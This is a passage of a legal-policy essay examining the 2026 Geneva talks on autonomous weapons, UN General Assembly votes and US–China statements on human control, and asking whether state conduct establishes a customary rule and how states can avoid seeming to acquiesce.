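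The leading military powers have spoken about autonomous weapons in diplomacy, but their best-documented objections concern whether to negotiate a treaty. Most of the argument has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for particular weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

An expert group was due to finish a text on autonomous weapons in September 2026. On the last Friday, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that US and Russian opposition might prevent agreement, but the group agreed on a text the next day. AFP (2026) reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* that the text defines these weapons. An agreed definition could make later protests clearer, since governments disagree about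 whether a weapon counts as autonomous when a person chooses the area and the software picks the target.

The parties then met in November to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, according to NPR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

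*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) gives the fullest account of the final hours. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and relied partly on delegates' accounts of a closed meeting. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the text referred to a "framework protocol", then to a protocol, and then to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, it said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

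The parties therefore agreed to elaborate an instrument by consensus, with a target date of 2028, and left its legal status open. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Løvold thinks states wanting real limits will have to seek them elsewhere. The choice of verb may matter little in practice, because a group elaborating a text could still produce a binding protocol, but Russia or the United States could prevent that at any point.

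#### Opposing a treaty and denying a rule

A government can reject a new treaty because it thinks existing law is already strict enough, wants the law to stay permissive, or dislikes the forum. Russia's delegation reportedly said in Geneva that it had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind, which does not reveal Russia's view of customary law. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* lists Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents. None of these reports shows any of the three states denying that the law of armed conflict limits autonomous weapons.

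At one stage the draft said that the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only where necessary. Løvold presents this as one of the cuts that weakened the text. It did weaken the mandate for new law. But states can codify only law that already exists, so the wording might have helped someone argue that custom already contains limits, though it would not have shown what those limits are.

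The 98 supporters' wish for a treaty needs the same care, because it neither shows that a customary rule already exists nor concedes that none does. Opponents could ask why anyone would want a treaty banning something that custom already forbids, but states do write existing custom into treaties, as they did with diplomatic relations. An official statement that the law does not require human control would count directly against a customary red line. The nuclear powers made a comparable statement in 1996, when they insisted that they had kept the right to use their weapons.

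### Votes on autonomous weapons

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, first in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then in plenary. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* reports a 2024 committee vote of 161 in favour, 3 against and 13 abstaining. Its *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 156 in favour, 5 against and 8 abstaining in 2025. The number in favour rose to 163 in 2026, according to its *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

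These small changes in the totals probably reflect attendance more than law. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* explains that the total rose to 166 in plenary in 2024 because Botswana, Grenada and three other states added their votes. In 2025 it rose from 156 to 164 in less than four weeks. Changes in the leading states' votes are more informative. The United States voted for the first resolution in 2023 but joined Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi in voting against the third in 2025.

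The United States also changed its vote on a separate resolution about military AI, from yes in 2024 to no in 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, it objected to global governance of the technology, which is open opposition, but to international control in general. Russia's explanation in 2023 was about procedure. According to the United Nations record of the debate, its delegate, Belousov, complained that the autonomous weapons resolution would undermine the expert group in Geneva. Three years later, Russia would not let the parties in Geneva use the word "negotiate". The two positions are consistent if Russia wants to keep the subject in Geneva and avoid a treaty there, though this is an inference from its conduct.

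China and six other states abstained in 2025, and another 16 members did not vote. An abstention differs slightly from silence because the delegate was present and recorded a choice, so nobody could later say that China had been unaware of the issue. But it reveals as little as silence would about what China thinks the law is.

Even the 164 votes in favour of the 2025 text are weak evidence of a customary red line against autonomous weapons, though they are good evidence that existing law applies to such weapons. The text stresses "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force" but does not state that the law requires a human to approve an attack. It also calls on the parties to the weapons convention to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations". A government could vote for all of this while believing that no specific ban exists.

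A state's explanation of its vote can go further than the resolution's text. After voting for the 2023 resolution, Egypt told the committee that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people. It also wanted to preserve the principle of human responsibility for any use of lethal force, according to the United Nations' summary, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Preserving a principle implies that it already exists, so the statement leans towards a legal view, but Egypt did not explicitly say that the principle was law. If fifty governments said so in their explanations, that would be much better evidence of a customary rule than another fifty votes.

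### What the United States and China reportedly agreed

The leading AI states may also reach an understanding without writing it down. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) quotes China's account, which was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

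Bessent's remark is some evidence of American policy but much weaker evidence of China's, because he was describing what another government had accepted. The two versions also differ, since a person who switches on a weapon in the morning is involved in its decisions but may have no control over whom it attacks in the afternoon. Neither version refers to a legal obligation.

China's failure to correct Bessent's account shows at most that it did not mind being associated with a vague principle. The silence could be read as acceptance, since the remark was public and China plainly had an interest in how he described its position. But only a few weeks have passed, and it is uncertain what exactly China would have been accepting. If both governments later repeated the principle in writing and called it a legal requirement, the Shenzhen talks might look like the start of a rule. Until then they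 are a political signal, though an important one because the experts in London thought US–China coordination was a prerequisite for any universal red line on loss of control.

### Protests in a confidential channel

After an earlier summit in September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's network, a quick private explanation through this channel might prevent retaliation. But if the channel were confidential, it could also carry legal objections that nobody else would see.

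Secrecy would do little harm between the two governments. If China told the United States privately that the intrusion had violated Chinese sovereignty, the United States could not later say that China had acquiesced.

If China protested an intrusion only in a private message to one rival, other states would see that it had suffered the intrusion and said nothing. Some might conclude that it thought the intrusion lawful. Small countries that usually wait to see how the major powers react might decide not to object either, and a lawyer who collected the reactions years later would count them all, including China, as silent. China could also lose a possible exemption as a persistent objector, since a message to one rival would probably not be public enough.

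If everything sent through the channel were published, either government would be unlikely to use it to report an embarrassing accident. It would be better to keep the facts private and publish the legal position. China could announce that it had objected to an AI incident and name the rule at issue, without describing the network or how it had detected the intrusion. The American Freedom of Navigation reports similarly list the challenged claims without the diplomatic notes.

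### Ways to stop others from reading silence as consent

The easiest precaution for a government is to issue a general statement reserving its legal position, for example on whether software may select human targets. The statement should go to every UN member as an official document, as Mexico's statements on self-defence did, because the states that most need to see it may miss a note on a ministry's website.

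Such a reservation protects the state that makes it but does nothing to establish a red line. To do that, the government would have to say what it thinks the law requires, for example that a person must approve each attack on a human being. That statement would constrain the government much more, because it would also apply to its own forces and its allies' forces. States that are developing such weapons, or that depend on a state developing them, will tend to choose the vaguer reservation.

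A joint protest suits states that fear retaliation, because the acting state would find it harder to punish forty governments than one. The wording is likely to be weakened in negotiation, as the text in Geneva was when delegates tried to satisfy everyone, but a protest does not need unanimity, so the group can leave out any government that insists on weaker language. If most of the 98 states that supported a treaty objected to a claimed right to use autonomous weapons against people, they would almost certainly prevent that right from becoming a general rule. Creating a ban would be harder, because it would still need some acceptance by the states that have the weapons.

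The most ambitious remedy would be an agreed form for reporting incidents. A state would record what its AI system did, what a person had decided beforehand, whether anyone could have intervened, and which legal rule the state relied on. This would give other governments reliable facts and a legal claim to answer, which they have mostly lacked. It would also be the hardest remedy to obtain, because governments would very probably invoke national security to avoid reporting on weapons, just as the experts in London expected them to do to escape red lines.

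| Remedy | Cost to the state | Likely effect on custom |
|---|---|---|
| General reservation | Low: one document and no accusation | Protects the state's own position but does not support a ban |
| Statement of what the law requires | Medium: also limits its own forces | Protects its position and gives evidence for a ban |
| Joint protest after an incident | Medium: slow drafting, but shared political risk | Can stop a claimed permission from becoming general |
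| Agreed incident reports | High: reveals military technology and needs rivals' consent | Makes both protests and silence easier to interpret |

These assessments are inferences from how states have behaved in other fields, since no government appears to have tried the full set for AI. Agreed reports could also harm the states they are meant to help. Once every government receives a clear account of each incident and the legal claim behind it, a government that stays silent can no longer say it did not know. A poor country that could not be said to have acquiesced in an attack it had never heard of might then have to answer dozens of reports a year to avoid seeming to accept the claims in them. The states that draw up the form should therefore agree at the same time that failing to answer a report does not amount to acceptance.
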